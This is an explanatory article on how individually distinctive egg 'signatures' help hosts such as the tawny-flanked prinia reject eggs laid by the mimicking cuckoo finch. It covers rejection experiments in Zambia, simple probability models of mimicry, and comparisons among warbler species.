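# Individual signatures as a defence against mimics

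## What is an egg signature, and what does it protect against?

A brood parasite is an animal that leaves its young for another animal, the host, to raise. Parasitic birds usually do this by laying eggs in the host's nest, and many lay eggs that closely resemble the host's own. In some host species, eggs differ so much between females that no single imitation could pass as the host's own in every nest. Biologists call each female's distinctive set of marks a signature. The best-studied case is the tawny-flanked prinia (*Prinia subflava*), a small African warbler, and its parasite the cuckoo finch (*Anomalospiza imberbis*), a grassland finch that raises none of its own young.

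### The cuckoo finch and the prinia

Much of the research on the two birds comes from farmland in the Choma District of southern Zambia, where collectors were gathering eggs in the 1970s. Prinias breed there in the rainy months at the start of the year. They weave a nest with a side entrance and stitch it among the broad leaves of a small shrub. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, put the rate of attempted parasitism at more than 19% for prinias and more than 8% for the red-faced cisticola, a related warbler that nests in similar plants. Both figures are minimums, since a host that quickly throws out a foreign egg may leave nothing for a fieldworker to find. The finch parasitises four warbler species around Choma. The prinia is the most common of them and has the most variable egg patterns, according to *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect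 mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*.

A prinia that accepts a cuckoo finch egg usually loses its whole brood. Feeney, Troscianko and colleagues (2015) explain in *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird* that the female finch removes at least one host egg when she lays, and that her chick usually outcompetes all the host's young. The foster parents then feed the finch chick for about eighteen days in the nest and for ten to forty days after it leaves.

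Prinias mob cuckoo finches near the nest to keep them from laying in it, but the female finch looks very much like the female southern red bishop, a common and harmless weaver bird. When Feeney and colleagues set preserved specimens beside prinia nests, the prinias attacked the females of both species equally. Prinias that had seen either female were also more likely to reject a foreign egg than those that had seen a male bishop. Once a foreign egg is in the nest, the prinia's remaining defence is to find it, puncture it and throw it out.

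### From rejection to forgery, and from forgery to variety

When hosts throw out mismatched eggs, the cuckoo finches whose eggs happen to look right produce most of the chicks, so over many generations the parasite's eggs come to resemble the host's. This has happened separately for different hosts. The cuckoo finch has several host races (gentes, singular gens), which are maternal lines that each specialise on one host species. The prinia line and the red-faced cisticola line, for example, each lay eggs that look like their own host's.

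When hosts reject mismatched eggs, parasites evolve better mimicry, which makes that defence less effective. A prinia that notices only glaring mismatches will now keep many of the finch eggs she receives, and any host that does a little better leaves more young. Spottiswoode and Stevens describe two ways to do better. Hosts can detect smaller differences between a foreign egg and their own, or their eggs can evolve to differ more from the parasite's and from other hosts' eggs, so that even a host with a crude eye finds a mismatch. According to the University of Cambridge's (2013) summary of the Zambian findings, red-faced cisticolas have mostly gone the first way, with very fine discrimination and only moderately variable eggs, while prinias have mostly gone the second. *Experimental evidence that cuckoos choose host nests following an egg matching strategy* describes the same sequence for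 cuckoos, in which rejection leads to mimicry and mimicry leads to more varied host eggs.

Charles Swynnerton, who did pioneering work on egg rejection in south-eastern Africa, proposed the second route in 1918. According to *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* (Caves, Dixit and colleagues, 2021), he reasoned that the more the females of a population differ in their eggs, the harder it is for a parasite to lay an egg that a large share of them will accept.

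A signature works best against a parasite that can neither change the look of its eggs nor choose which host to target, and the cuckoo finch seems close to this. A female lays the same type of egg throughout her life, according to the University of Cambridge. Caves and colleagues note that she also lays haphazardly among the nests of her host species, rather than seeking out prinias whose eggs match hers. Whether her egg matches those in the nest therefore depends on chance. Prinias with uncommon eggs should do best (a rare-type advantage), because few finches will lay eggs that match theirs.

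The Cambridge biologist Claire Spottiswoode has compared prinia eggs with banknotes, whose complicated markings are hard to counterfeit. The comparison fits the eggs' intricacy better than their variety from one female to another. All notes of one denomination carry the same watermark, so a forger who can copy it can spend the fakes in any shop. Prinia eggs are more like signatures on cheques, because learning to forge one customer's signature is little help in forging another's.

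### What the terms mean

The parts of an egg signature include eggshell colour, luminance (how light or dark the egg looks) and several aspects of pattern, according to *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures*. Suppose one prinia lays pale blue eggs with fine brown speckles, and her neighbour lays reddish eggs with heavy blotches. Each combination is a signature if the female lays it consistently and most other females lay eggs that look different.

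Distinctiveness is how much signatures differ between individuals of the same population, such as the difference between the blue speckled eggs and the reddish blotched ones, measured across all the females. Consistency is how alike one female's eggs are. The first prinia's consistency is high if her eggs are all the same blue with the same fine speckling, and lower if one of them is nearly white. The template is the host's stored reference for her own eggs, which is usually learned. For this prinia it would be something like "pale blue, fine speckles".

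The host can then make two kinds of error. If she keeps a bluish speckled egg that a finch laid in her nest, that is a false acceptance (a Type II error), and she will probably lose the brood. If she lays one egg with unusually heavy speckling and throws it out as foreign, that is a false rejection (a Type I error), and she loses one chick. Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* that hosts that react to smaller differences should keep fewer parasitic eggs but lose more of their own.

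Distinctiveness and consistency both ease this trade-off. Distinctiveness reduces false acceptances because a finch egg is, on average, less like the host egg it has to match. According to Caves and colleagues, consistency reduces both false acceptances and false rejections. A foreign egg stands out more in a uniform clutch, and a female whose eggs are all alike has less reason to suspect one of them.

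Prinia eggs vary unpredictably between females, so a finch that has perfectly copied one female's eggs has learned almost nothing about her neighbour's. A female gains nothing, however, by varying her own eggs. If she changed her design from one day to the next, she would have no usable template and would repeatedly throw out her own eggs. Spottiswoode and Stevens found relatively little variation within clutches in all three host species they compared. Eggs from the same nest were similar enough in colour for them to take one egg's colour as a fair sample of the clutch.

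It is less clear how stable a signature has to be. *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* (Moskát, Bán and Hauber, 2014) reports that the eggs of the great reed warbler, a European host of the common cuckoo, vary a good deal in appearance within a season and from year to year. Such a host can presumably recognise its clutch only if it updates its template at each nesting attempt.

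### Comparing with memory, or picking the odd one out

A bird could find a foreign egg without a template by throwing out whichever egg least resembles the rest of the clutch. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* (Yan, Wang and Liang, 2025) calls this discordancy-based recognition and distinguishes it from template-based recognition, where the bird compares each egg with an internal representation of her own. The two can operate together. Discordancy-based recognition depends on the host's own eggs being in the majority, and a bird that relied on it alone would throw out her last remaining egg if the others were all a parasite's. With a template, she can judge a single egg in an otherwise empty nest.

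Yan and colleagues tested this on Oriental reed warblers in north-east China. They put budgerigar eggs, which are plain and look nothing like a warbler's, into finished nests before the owners had laid. The warblers rejected all 12, by removing the egg or abandoning the nest. They also rejected 10 of 12 budgerigar eggs painted with black spots. When the nest held several host eggs to compare with, they rejected 13 of 15 plain eggs and 10 of 15 spotted ones. An odd-one-out rule predicts more rejection at this stage, but the rates were if anything lower. The statistical analysis found no clear effect of stage, so the drop may be noise.

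These warblers seem to have some kind of template, but perhaps not an individual one. They accepted all 30 eggs that came from other females of their own species, in both empty and full nests. The template may describe reed warbler eggs in general, in which case it wouldn't help against a parasite that closely copies the species' typical egg. A signature works only if the template is of the female's own eggs. Yan and colleagues also allow that the birds may keep any egg they are unsure about, because throwing out one of their own would be worse.

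The most obvious source of such a template is learning, and Moskát and colleagues looked for signs of it in great reed warblers in Hungary. They parasitised the same 34 nests twice, once before the owner had laid and once when she had five eggs. Among the females whose age they knew, seven of the eight first-time breeders accepted the foreign egg both times. The eleven older females rejected more often, and more of them did so at the second attempt than at the first. This would be expected if a young bird has to see her own eggs before she can tell that another is foreign. The sample is small, however, and the researchers point out that older females differ in other ways too, such as having seen more cuckoos. They call the result consistent with learning but not a direct test of it.

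For prinias, the evidence favours a template. Stevens, Troscianko and Spottiswoode (2013), in *Repeated targeting of the same hosts by a brood parasite*, found that prinias reject eggs that differ from an internal template, but do so less often, and only for larger differences, as the proportion of foreign eggs in the nest rises. If a prinia relied only on her memory, the other eggs in the nest should not affect her decision. They apparently do, so either prinias give some weight to the rest of the clutch or a nest full of strange eggs makes the memory harder to apply.

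### Measuring an egg as a bird sees it

All of this depends on measuring how different two eggs look to a bird, which people judge poorly by eye. Birds have four types of single cone cell for colour, one of them sensitive to ultraviolet light, which people cannot see. They also have double cones, which seem to detect brightness.

Spottiswoode and Stevens averaged five readings of the light reflected by an egg's background colour and measured the light inside the nests. From these they calculated how much light each type of cone in a bird's eye would catch. Dividing out overall brightness leaves four numbers for colour, and the double cones supply a fifth for luminance. Nobody had measured the eyes of prinias or cisticolas, so they used figures for the blue tit, whose vision is better known. Repeating the calculation with figures for other songbirds made a negligible difference.

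Five measures of each egg's pattern came from photographs. A computer filter split each photograph into seven images, each containing only the markings within one range of sizes. The strengths of these images gave the most common marking size, how much that size dominated the pattern, and how strongly the markings contrasted with the background. A black-and-white version of the photograph gave the share of the shell that the markings covered and how unevenly they were spread between the egg's two ends.

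That makes ten numbers per egg. After scaling each number by its maximum, the researchers treated each egg as a point in ten-dimensional space and measured the difference between two eggs as the straight-line distance between their points. Their index of distinctiveness is the average distance between all pairs of eggs in a species. It was 0.651 for prinias, 0.461 for rattling cisticolas (a third warbler, which the finch does not currently use at the site) and 0.381 for red-faced cisticolas. To measure consistency, Caves and colleagues picked two eggs at random from each clutch, averaged these within-clutch distances across the species, and subtracted the result from one.

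The index weights all ten traits equally, which is an obvious weakness because the birds may not. Spottiswoode and Stevens kept them all because rejection experiments on living birds cannot show which traits mattered in the past. The index is a reasonable way to compare species, but it is less useful as a guide to what any particular prinia will notice.

### Signatures without a second species

A foreign egg can also come from a neighbour. In many bird species, females sometimes lay in each other's nests, and the owner then cares for a chick that is not hers. Crowding alone may also favour signatures, since a seabird on a packed ledge has to know which egg to sit on. Common and thick-billed murres, which breed in dense colonies on open cliffs, recognise their own eggs, and those eggs have much stronger signatures than the eggs of razorbills and dovekies, relatives that nest less densely and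 often in burrows.

In *Interclutch variability in egg characteristics in two species of rail*, Johnson and McRae (2022) looked for signatures in two marsh birds that sometimes lay eggs in the nests of their own species. They used pattern-matching software to compare photographs of 338 king rail eggs from North Carolina and 364 common moorhen eggs from England. In both species the patterns differed detectably between clutches, but the signatures were weak. Even with the eggs' dimensions and amount of pigment added, a statistical classifier put only 20.4% of the rail eggs and 32.7% of the moorhen eggs in the right clutch. That is far better than guessing among some sixty clutches, but far too inaccurate for a bird to rely on to recognise its own eggs. Even these figures may be too high, because eggs from the same clutch were photographed together under the same lighting.

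Neither population had a well-developed habit of recognising and rejecting foreign eggs, although neighbours parasitised at least 10% of the moorhen nests each year. Johnson and McRae suggest that the signatures may survive from a time of heavier parasitism, which is possible but hard to check. *A machine learning approach to facilitate parasitic egg identification* confirms that the eggs of one female barn swallow are more alike than the eggs of different females, yet in earlier experiments swallows also failed to reject other swallows' eggs.

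## How can variation among hosts defeat a good mimic?

Even a host that is good at rejecting foreign eggs will lose her brood to a parasite whose egg happens to look like hers. How often this happens depends on how many kinds of egg the hosts lay, how common each kind is, and which kinds the parasites lay. Simple arithmetic shows that hosts can escape most of the time even when every parasite egg is a perfect copy of some host's egg.

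### When eggs come in types

Suppose eggs come in a few distinct types. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the shares of host females that lay each type, and q₁, q₂, q₃ the shares of parasites that lay a copy of it. Parasites lay at random with respect to egg type, and a host accepts a foreign egg only if it is of her own type. The chance that a type 1 egg lands in a type 1 nest is p₁q₁, so the overall chance of acceptance is

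p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + …

If hosts lay three types of egg, in shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and every parasite copies the most common type, hosts accept half of the parasite eggs. If the parasites instead copy the three types in the same proportions as the hosts, hosts accept only 38% (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). The parasites do worse even though they now copy every type, because more of their eggs end up in the wrong nests.

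If the host egg types are equally common, each parasite egg matches the same share of nests, so the mix of parasite eggs doesn't affect how many are accepted. With six equally common types, hosts accept one parasite egg in six. The defence needs the types to be fairly even in frequency. If 90% of hosts laid one of the six types, a parasite that copied it would succeed 90% of the time.

The zitting cisticola, another warbler that the cuckoo finch parasitises in Zambia, comes close to this simple case. Its eggs are blue or white, and their markings are small speckles or large blotches, either pale or dark. Dixit and colleagues put an egg from another female of the same species into each of 90 nests. The cisticolas rejected 51 of the 52 eggs that differed from their own in at least one of these traits and accepted 35 of the 38 that did not. They accepted 40% overall, but only because 42% of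 the eggs matched, as the researchers had to use whatever eggs were available. The researchers estimated that cisticolas would accept 15.4% of eggs paired at random, which is close to one in six.

### Why rare eggs do well, and for how long

Suppose again that every parasite copies the most common host type. Suppose also that parasites lay in one nest in five, that a host who accepts a parasite egg raises no young of her own, and that a host who rejects it loses nothing. Hosts of the most common type then raise 80% as many young as the others. If daughters lay the same type as their mothers, the most common type falls from 50% of hosts to 44% in one generation. This rare-type advantage exists only because no parasite is copying the rarer eggs yet, not because those eggs are better made or harder to copy.

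The advantage shrinks as parasites adapt. The table shows the same hosts facing all three parasite types, which start out equally common. Each parasite type leaves daughters in proportion to the share of its eggs that hosts accept.

| Generation | Hosts of types 1, 2, 3 (%) | Parasites of types 1, 2, 3 (%) | Parasite eggs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 30, 20 | 33, 33, 33 | 33% |
| 1 | 50, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 20 | 38% |
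| 3 | 46, 32, 22 | 77, 17, 5 | 42% |
| 6 | 34, 38, 28 | 89, 10, 1 | 35% |
| 8 | 27, 41, 32 | 86, 14, 1 | 29% |

After one generation the parasites match the hosts in their proportions of each type, but parasites that copy the most common host type still do best, so their share keeps growing. The hosts change more slowly because only one in five receives a parasite egg, while every parasite egg has to get past a host. By generation 6 the second host type has become the most common, but 89% of the parasites still copy the first. Two generations later the parasites are doing worse than if they had laid the three types in equal numbers. Parasites that copy the second type then do best, and their share begins to grow.

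Whether such a chase settles down depends partly on how often new types arise. Liang, Yang and Takasu (2017), in *How can distinct egg polymorphism be maintained in the rufescent prinia*, modelled the rufescent prinia, an Asian relative of the tawny-flanked prinia, and its parasite, the plaintive cuckoo. The rufescent prinia lays white or blue eggs, with or without spots, which makes four types. In the model, cuckoos lay in a random 5% of nests, and daughters inherit their mother's egg type unless a mutation changes its colour or spotting. Hosts accept 80% of eggs of their own type, 10% of those that differ in colour or spotting, and 1% of those that differ in both.

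With these numbers, the four types settle at a quarter each if each trait mutates more than about twice in a thousand births. At lower rates they rise and fall indefinitely. Mutation steadies the system by turning some of the common type into rarer ones, which limits how common any type can become. The researchers consider mutation rates between one in ten thousand and one in a million realistic, so on these assumptions cycles look more likely than a steady balance. An earlier model of parrotbills and common cuckoos, in *Modelling the maintenance of egg polymorphism in avian brood parasites* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2012), also produced both outcomes, depending on how sensitive the hosts were to foreign eggs and how parasites targeted nests.

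Variety protects the hosts in either case. In the 2017 model, the average chance that a host accepts a parasite's egg is 25% when each type makes up a quarter of the eggs, compared with 80% if all hosts and parasites laid the same type. A cycle would be hard to see in the field because it lasts about 100 generations when cuckoos parasitise 5% of nests. Its length varies with the inverse square root of the parasitism rate, so it would double if the rate fell to a quarter of that level.

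In southern China, field biologists have found all four egg types in the prinia but only the two spotted ones in the cuckoo. The model predicts that this will change, which field biologists could check, because prinias with plain eggs would always do better than those with spotted eggs. Liang and colleagues suggest that plain cuckoo eggs may exist but be too rare to have turned up in a small sample, in which case they should spread. They also suggest that the cuckoos may be adapted to a different host, the common tailorbird, whose eggs always have spots.

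### Takasu's models of egg appearance

All of this assumes that eggs come in distinct types from the start. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of egg appearance in avian brood parasitism* (Takasu, 2003) instead models egg appearance on a continuous scale and follows the distribution of host and parasite eggs from one generation to the next. In the model, parasite eggs at first evolve to match host eggs as the host eggs evolve away from them, as in the usual picture of an arms race. Eventually both populations split into separate types, even if egg appearance initially varied smoothly.

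*Models of co-evolution in host-parasite interactions*, a set of lecture slides by Takasu, describes a model of this kind. A single number represents each egg's appearance, and daughters inherit it from their mothers. Parasites find nests at random, and the share of nests they find rises with the parasite population but levels off. A host whose own egg has the value x accepts a parasite egg with the value y with probability exp[−γ(x − y)²], where γ is the hosts' sensitivity to differences. If γ is 1, hosts accept 78% of eggs that differ from their own by half a unit, 37% at one unit, and 2% at two. Hosts raise young only if they escape parasitism or reject the foreign egg, and crowding limits the total number of hosts.

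Types form in this model because parasites can't cover the whole scale. As they follow the hosts towards one end, the few hosts at the other end face almost no parasites and begin to multiply. Some parasites then do well by copying those hosts, and the process continues until several clusters remain. More sensitive hosts form more clusters, because each parasite type can then exploit only a narrow band of hosts.

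The result changes if both parents contribute to egg appearance. When each daughter's eggs fall around the midpoint between her parents' values, interbreeding blends the types together and separate clusters don't form. If the daughters of a parasite pair vary enough relative to those of a host pair, parasite eggs cover the scale on both sides of the host average, so hosts gain nothing by changing their eggs and the system reaches equilibrium. If they vary less, the host average keeps changing and the parasites never quite match it. Takasu finds that such cycles can occur when both parents contribute in only one of the two species. In *A theoretical consideration on co-evolutionary interactions between avian brood parasites* (2005), Takasu argues that good mimicry can become unstable once hosts change their own eggs, and that the course of the arms race depends on the details of how hosts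 and parasites interact.

These models are better for showing what could happen than for predicting what a particular population will do. They describe each egg with a single number, which is a poor description of a prinia egg. The equations also ignore chance, so a vanishingly small group of hosts at one end of the scale can recover and take over, which Takasu calls unrealistic. He also simulated populations of individual birds and found that chance can keep distinct types from becoming established. There is some field evidence that eggs change within a human lifetime, since prinia eggs from 2007 to 2009 differed from those of earlier decades, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *The Red Queen & Red (and Green and Blue) Eggs*.

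Takasu's slides also cover birds that parasitise their own species, such as the northern masked weaver, whose eggs differ greatly between females. Each simulated bird inherits the share of her eggs that she lays in other birds' nests, her chance of rejecting a foreign egg, and the look of her own eggs. When mutation produces plenty of variety in egg appearance, rejection works well and parasitism stays low. If mutation produces little variety, the birds end up laying nearly identical eggs and parasitism is common, even though they are still inclined to reject foreign eggs. Selection can only favour rare eggs if some birds already lay them, so a population that starts with too little variety may never develop signatures.

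### When eggs vary continuously

Tawny-flanked prinia eggs vary continuously, so the chance that a parasite's egg matches a host's depends on how much the eggs vary and how small a difference the host can detect. Suppose that a trait, such as the darkness of the egg's background, has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution among hosts, with standard deviation s. Suppose also that the trait has the same distribution among parasites, so their mimicry is perfect for the population as a whole, and that a host accepts a foreign egg if it differs from her own by less than a threshold t.

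The difference between a random host egg and a random parasite egg is also normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation s√2. The chance of acceptance is therefore

2Φ(t/(s√2)) − 1

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With t = 0.5 this is about 28% when s = 1 and about 14% when s = 2. Doubling the spread of the eggs roughly halves the parasites' success, even though their eggs have spread out just as much.

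A parasite can do better by laying eggs that match the host average. When s = 1, hosts accept such an egg about 38% of the time, because more hosts lie close to the average than to any other value. But if all the parasites did this, only hosts within half a unit of the average would accept their eggs. Selection would then favour the hosts further out, and the host population would become more varied.

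Unusual hosts are safer even when the parasites vary as much as the hosts do. This is the rare-type advantage for a trait that varies continuously. With s = 1 and t = 0.5, an average host accepts 38% of the parasite eggs she receives, a host one standard deviation from the average accepts 24%, and a host two standard deviations away accepts 6%.

The formula depends only on the ratio of t to s, so a host population could get the same protection by halving its threshold as by doubling its spread. Similarly, when Spottiswoode and Stevens simulated cuckoo finches laying at random, the varied eggs of prinias and the sharp discrimination of red-faced cisticolas gave about the same benefit.

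The two defences differ in how many of her own eggs a host throws out by mistake. Suppose a female's own eggs vary around her template with a standard deviation of 0.2. She would reject about 1% of them with a threshold of 0.5, but about 21% with a threshold of 0.25. Greater variety between females doesn't increase these mistakes as long as each female's eggs stay as consistent as before. If her own eggs also became twice as variable, she would reject about 21% of them even with a threshold of 0.5. This matters because species whose eggs differ more between females also tend to have less consistent clutches, as Dixit and colleagues note.

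### When several traits must match

A host may reject a foreign egg that differs from its own in colour, brightness or pattern. Suppose a parasite's egg has a 28% chance of matching the host's in each of these traits. If the traits vary independently, the chance that all three match is 0.28 × 0.28 × 0.28, or about 2%. If they are perfectly correlated, an egg that matches in one trait matches in all three, so the chance is still 28%. Extra traits help the host only to the extent that they can't be predicted from the others.

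A partial correlation between traits reduces the number of egg types, as in the zitting cisticola. Two colours, two sizes of marking and two shades of marking could make eight types, which would reduce acceptance of a mimic's eggs to 12.5%. But no female lays eggs with large dark blotches, so there are only six types. Dixit and colleagues compared four host species and found that the traits birds used to reject eggs were at most weakly correlated.

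Checking more traits also makes a host more likely to reject her own eggs by mistake. A 1.2% chance of wrongly rejecting an egg on one trait becomes 3.6% on three independent traits. In this example, cutting acceptance of parasitic eggs from 28% to 2% easily outweighs the extra false rejections, but they would matter more to a host that parasites rarely visit.

### A near-perfect mimic that usually fails

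The best test of the idea so far comes from another pair of birds at Choma, the African cuckoo and its host, the fork-tailed drongo. Drongo eggs range from white to reddish-brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched, and the cuckoo's eggs cover the same range. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, found that the average cuckoo egg and the average drongo egg are too close in colour for a drongo to tell apart. Their patterns differed clearly only in the extent and placement of the markings. A statistical classifier that used colour and pattern identified the species correctly about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing.

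Lund and colleagues then replaced an egg in each of 114 drongo nests with one from another drongo, usually choosing one that looked similar to the clutch. The drongos rejected 76 of these eggs. A combined measure of the difference in pattern explained their decisions better than any single trait, so a drongo probably reacts to whatever is wrong with a particular egg. Using this measure, the researchers estimated that drongos would reject 93.7% of real cuckoo eggs in randomly chosen nests.

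To see how much of this was due to variety, they repeated the calculation for an imaginary population in which every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo laid the average cuckoo egg. Predicted rejection fell to 35.9%, so cuckoos would succeed 64% of the time, compared with 6% against real drongos.

The exact figures are uncertain because Lund and colleagues had only 28 cuckoo eggs from different females, and their model accounted for about 30% of the variation in the drongos' decisions. Drongos that all laid the same egg might also have evolved to look more closely. But the gap between 36% and 94% is so wide that variety very likely accounts for most of it.

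African cuckoos are still fairly common despite the drongos' defence. If a female lays 20 eggs a year, about 1.3 escape rejection, and after losses of whole nests she raises about one chick every four years. Lund and colleagues suggest that cuckoos may live long enough to make up for this, or that cuckoos from places with less well-defended drongos may keep the local population going.

### What the calculations take for granted

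All the figures above assume that parasites lay at random. A parasite that could compare nests and recognise eggs of her own type would do much better. With six equally common egg types, a parasite that looked into three nests would find a match 42% of the time, compared with 17% for one that laid at random. Antonov, Stokke and colleagues point out in *Are Cuckoos Maximizing Egg Mimicry by Selecting Host Individuals* (2012) that she would have to know what her own eggs look like.

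Some cuckoos do seem to choose nests whose eggs match their own. *Experimental evidence that cuckoos choose host nests following an egg matching strategy* reports a test on Daurian redstarts in north-east China, which lay either blue or pink eggs. The local cuckoos lay pale blue ones. The researchers put two extra nest boxes beside each of 134 active nests, one with blue redstart eggs and one with pink. Cuckoos laid in 22 of these groups of three, and 20 times they picked a blue clutch. Random choice would have produced about 12. In *Random egg laying in host nests, rather than egg-matching*, Wang and Liang (2023) argued that random laying still explains the pattern of parasitism, and cited earlier experiments in which cuckoos ignored the look of host eggs.

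Chance alone is unlikely to explain 20 out of 22, but the cuckoos may not have been matching their own eggs. Redstarts with pink eggs reject cuckoo eggs more often, so a simple inherited preference for nests with blue eggs would benefit cuckoos just as much.

Plaintive cuckoos, by contrast, lay in tailorbird nests without regard to egg colour, even though tailorbirds reject almost every egg of the wrong colour. *Differences in the costs and benefits of choosiness may explain variation* (Zhang, Santema and colleagues, 2023), a reply to Wang and Liang, suggests that being choosy is worthwhile in some places but not in others. The redstart site had about 250 nests for perhaps 10 to 15 cuckoos, so a female had enough nests to be selective. Where nests are scarce, she might lose more by spending time searching than by having an egg rejected. Random laying is therefore a fair assumption for the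 cuckoo finch, which lays haphazardly, but other parasites may be choosy.

The calculations also assume that every host knows her own eggs. If a quarter of the hosts were first-time breeders that accepted any egg, acceptance with six equal types would rise from 17% to 37.5%. Variety also creates a problem for males that help guard the clutch. *Sex roles in egg recognition and egg polymorphism in avian brood parasitism* explains that a male that has learned the colour of one partner's eggs may later pair with a female that lays another colour, and throw out his own offspring. With six equal types, this mismatch would arise in five out of six new pairings. In that paper's model, learned recognition by males is a disadvantage unless all females lay the same kind of egg. In a species with signatures, the female that laid the eggs is therefore usually the only one that can safely judge them.

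Finally, variation among hosts protects them only if the parasite's disguise is fixed before she reaches the nest. This seems to hold for the cuckoo finch. Females inherit their egg mimicry from their mothers through the W chromosome, which only females carry, according to the University of Cambridge's *Scientists crack egg forging evolutionary puzzle*. The finch population can evolve to match changes in prinia eggs over many generations, but an individual finch can't change her egg to suit the clutch in front of her.

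## How well do prinias detect cuckoo finch eggs?

A prinia benefits from laying unusual eggs only if she notices a foreign egg in her nest. To find out what prinias notice, Spottiswoode and Stevens moved eggs between nests on the Choma farmland and recorded which ones the owners threw out (*Visual modeling shows that avian host parents use multiple visual cues*, 2010). A year later they published results for two other warbler species as well, to test whether species with less variable eggs compensate by looking more closely.

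### Swapping eggs between nests

The foreign eggs in these experiments came from other prinias, not from cuckoo finches. Feeney and colleagues, who later used the same method, explain that prinia eggs are easy to find and avoid the drawbacks of artificial ones. The method also suits this species unusually well because eggs differ so much between females that other prinias' eggs range from nearly identical to the owner's to obviously different.

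Spottiswoode and Stevens took out a host egg each time they put in a foreign one, as a laying finch does. They used each female only once. They measured the colour and pattern of both eggs, then checked the nest daily when they could. They counted the foreign egg as rejected if it disappeared while the rest of the clutch stayed, and as accepted if it was still there after three days. Three days seems long enough. *Visual complexity of egg patterns predicts egg rejection according to Weber's law*, which covers 126 later swaps in the same area, reports that prinias remove almost all the eggs they reject within that time.

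The prinias rejected 63 of 125 foreign eggs, but they wouldn't necessarily reject half of all cuckoo finch eggs. Spottiswoode and Stevens gave some females a good match for their own eggs and others a poor one, aiming to make the decisions harder than if they had moved eggs at random. They wanted to find out which differences matter, and an even split is ideal for that because it leaves plenty of rejected and accepted eggs to compare.

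### Which differences give an egg away

To compare them, the researchers used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of rejection from the measured differences between the foreign egg and the host's:

probability of rejection = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + …))

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the differences in each trait, and b₁, b₂ and so on are their fitted weights. A trait that the birds ignore should get a weight near zero.

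Colour and three of the five pattern measures predicted rejection: the most common marking size, how much that size dominates the pattern, and how unevenly the markings are spread between the two ends of the egg. In their 2011 reanalysis of the same trials, Spottiswoode and Stevens attributed 38% of the explained variation to colour and the rest to the three pattern measures. Brightness, the share of the shell that the markings cover, and the contrast between markings and background did not detectably improve the prediction.

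The researchers also compared 224 host eggs with 85 real cuckoo finch eggs. On average, the finch eggs match prinia eggs well in brightness, coverage and contrast, but they reflect relatively more ultraviolet light, and their markings are larger, more uniform in size and more concentrated at one end. These three consistent differences in pattern involve the same three traits that predicted rejection. If the two sets of traits were unrelated, the same three of the five pattern traits would appear in both one time in ten, so the match is suggestive but could still be luck.

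Prinias do best to give the most weight to the traits that finches copy badly, so there is good reason to expect that they do. In the earlier example, where a trait has a standard deviation of 1 and a prinia accepts any egg within 0.5 of her own, she accepts 28% of finch eggs if the two species have the same average. She accepts 22% if the finch average is one standard deviation off, and 11% if it is two off. Her own eggs are as close to her template as before, so she makes no more false rejections. She doesn't need experience of finch eggs to weigh the traits this way, because females that happened to weigh the right traits would have lost fewer broods and left more daughters.

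The same preference puts pressure on cuckoo finches to mimic those traits better, as the University of Cambridge noted when it announced the results. If they do, the most useful cues for a prinia will change over time.

Prinia eggs often have fine scribbles that cuckoo finch eggs lack. These should be the most reliable cue of all, but prinias seem not to use them, which doesn't fit this account. The egg swaps were a poor test of this because the foreign eggs were also prinia eggs and could have scribbles too. But prinias also seem to treat cuckoo finch eggs the same whether or not scribbles have been painted on them.

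Later studies support the role of colour more clearly than that of particular pattern traits. In a model that Dixit and colleagues fitted to prinia rejections, colour and coverage clearly predicted rejection, while the spread of the markings predicted it weakly. Spottiswoode and Stevens had found no consistent difference in coverage between host and finch eggs. In a smaller experiment by Feeney and colleagues, which measured pattern differently, only colour predicted rejection. Prinias evidently respond to pattern, but the aspects that appear to matter depend partly on the eggs in the experiment and how researchers measure them.

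In the 2011 analysis, the measured traits together explained only 26.7% of the variation in the prinias' decisions. Crude measurement probably accounts for some of the rest. Stoddard, Hogan and colleagues raised the figure to about 37% by adding the shape and orientation of the markings, which the original measures left out but a prinia may well see. The remainder could come from differences between the birds, such as their age or what they had recently seen near the nest.

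### Three warblers compared

For the 2011 comparison, Spottiswoode and Stevens used the same method on red-faced cisticolas, the finch's other regular host at the site, and on rattling cisticolas, which the finch does not parasitise there. The foreign eggs always came from the host's own species. Red-faced cisticolas rejected 33 of 59 eggs, and rattling cisticolas rejected 23 of 37.

These counts can't show which species is best at telling eggs apart. A foreign prinia egg may be blue where the owner's is red, whereas two red-faced cisticola eggs are usually much more alike. A cisticola that rejects half of the foreign eggs is therefore reacting to smaller differences than a prinia that rejects half. To account for this, the researchers used two indices, both based on the same ten-trait distance between eggs.

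The first measure is the index of distinctiveness, the average distance between different females' eggs. The second is the lower quartile of the distances between the foreign eggs a species rejected and the hosts' own eggs, so a quarter of the rejected eggs were closer to the host's own than this value. A high value means an egg has to look very different before the birds throw it out. The measure uses this quartile instead of the single closest rejected egg because one nervous bird, such as a host that had just seen a cuckoo finch, could have thrown out an egg it would normally have kept.

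| | Tawny-flanked prinia | Rattling cisticola | Red-faced cisticola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign eggs rejected | 63 of 125 | 23 of 37 | 33 of 59 |
| Average difference between females' eggs | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.381 |
| Difference needed for rejection (lower quartile) | 0.467 | 0.374 | 0.283 |
| Average difference from real finch eggs | 0.625 | no finch eggs | 0.471 |
| Simulated rejection of real finch eggs | 49% | no finch eggs | 52% |

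Prinias have the most varied eggs but are the worst at telling foreign eggs from their own, while the reverse is true of red-faced cisticolas. Cuckoo finches that lay in red-faced cisticola nests mimic their host's eggs more closely, in absolute terms, than those that lay in prinia nests, as they would need to do to fool a host that discriminates more finely.

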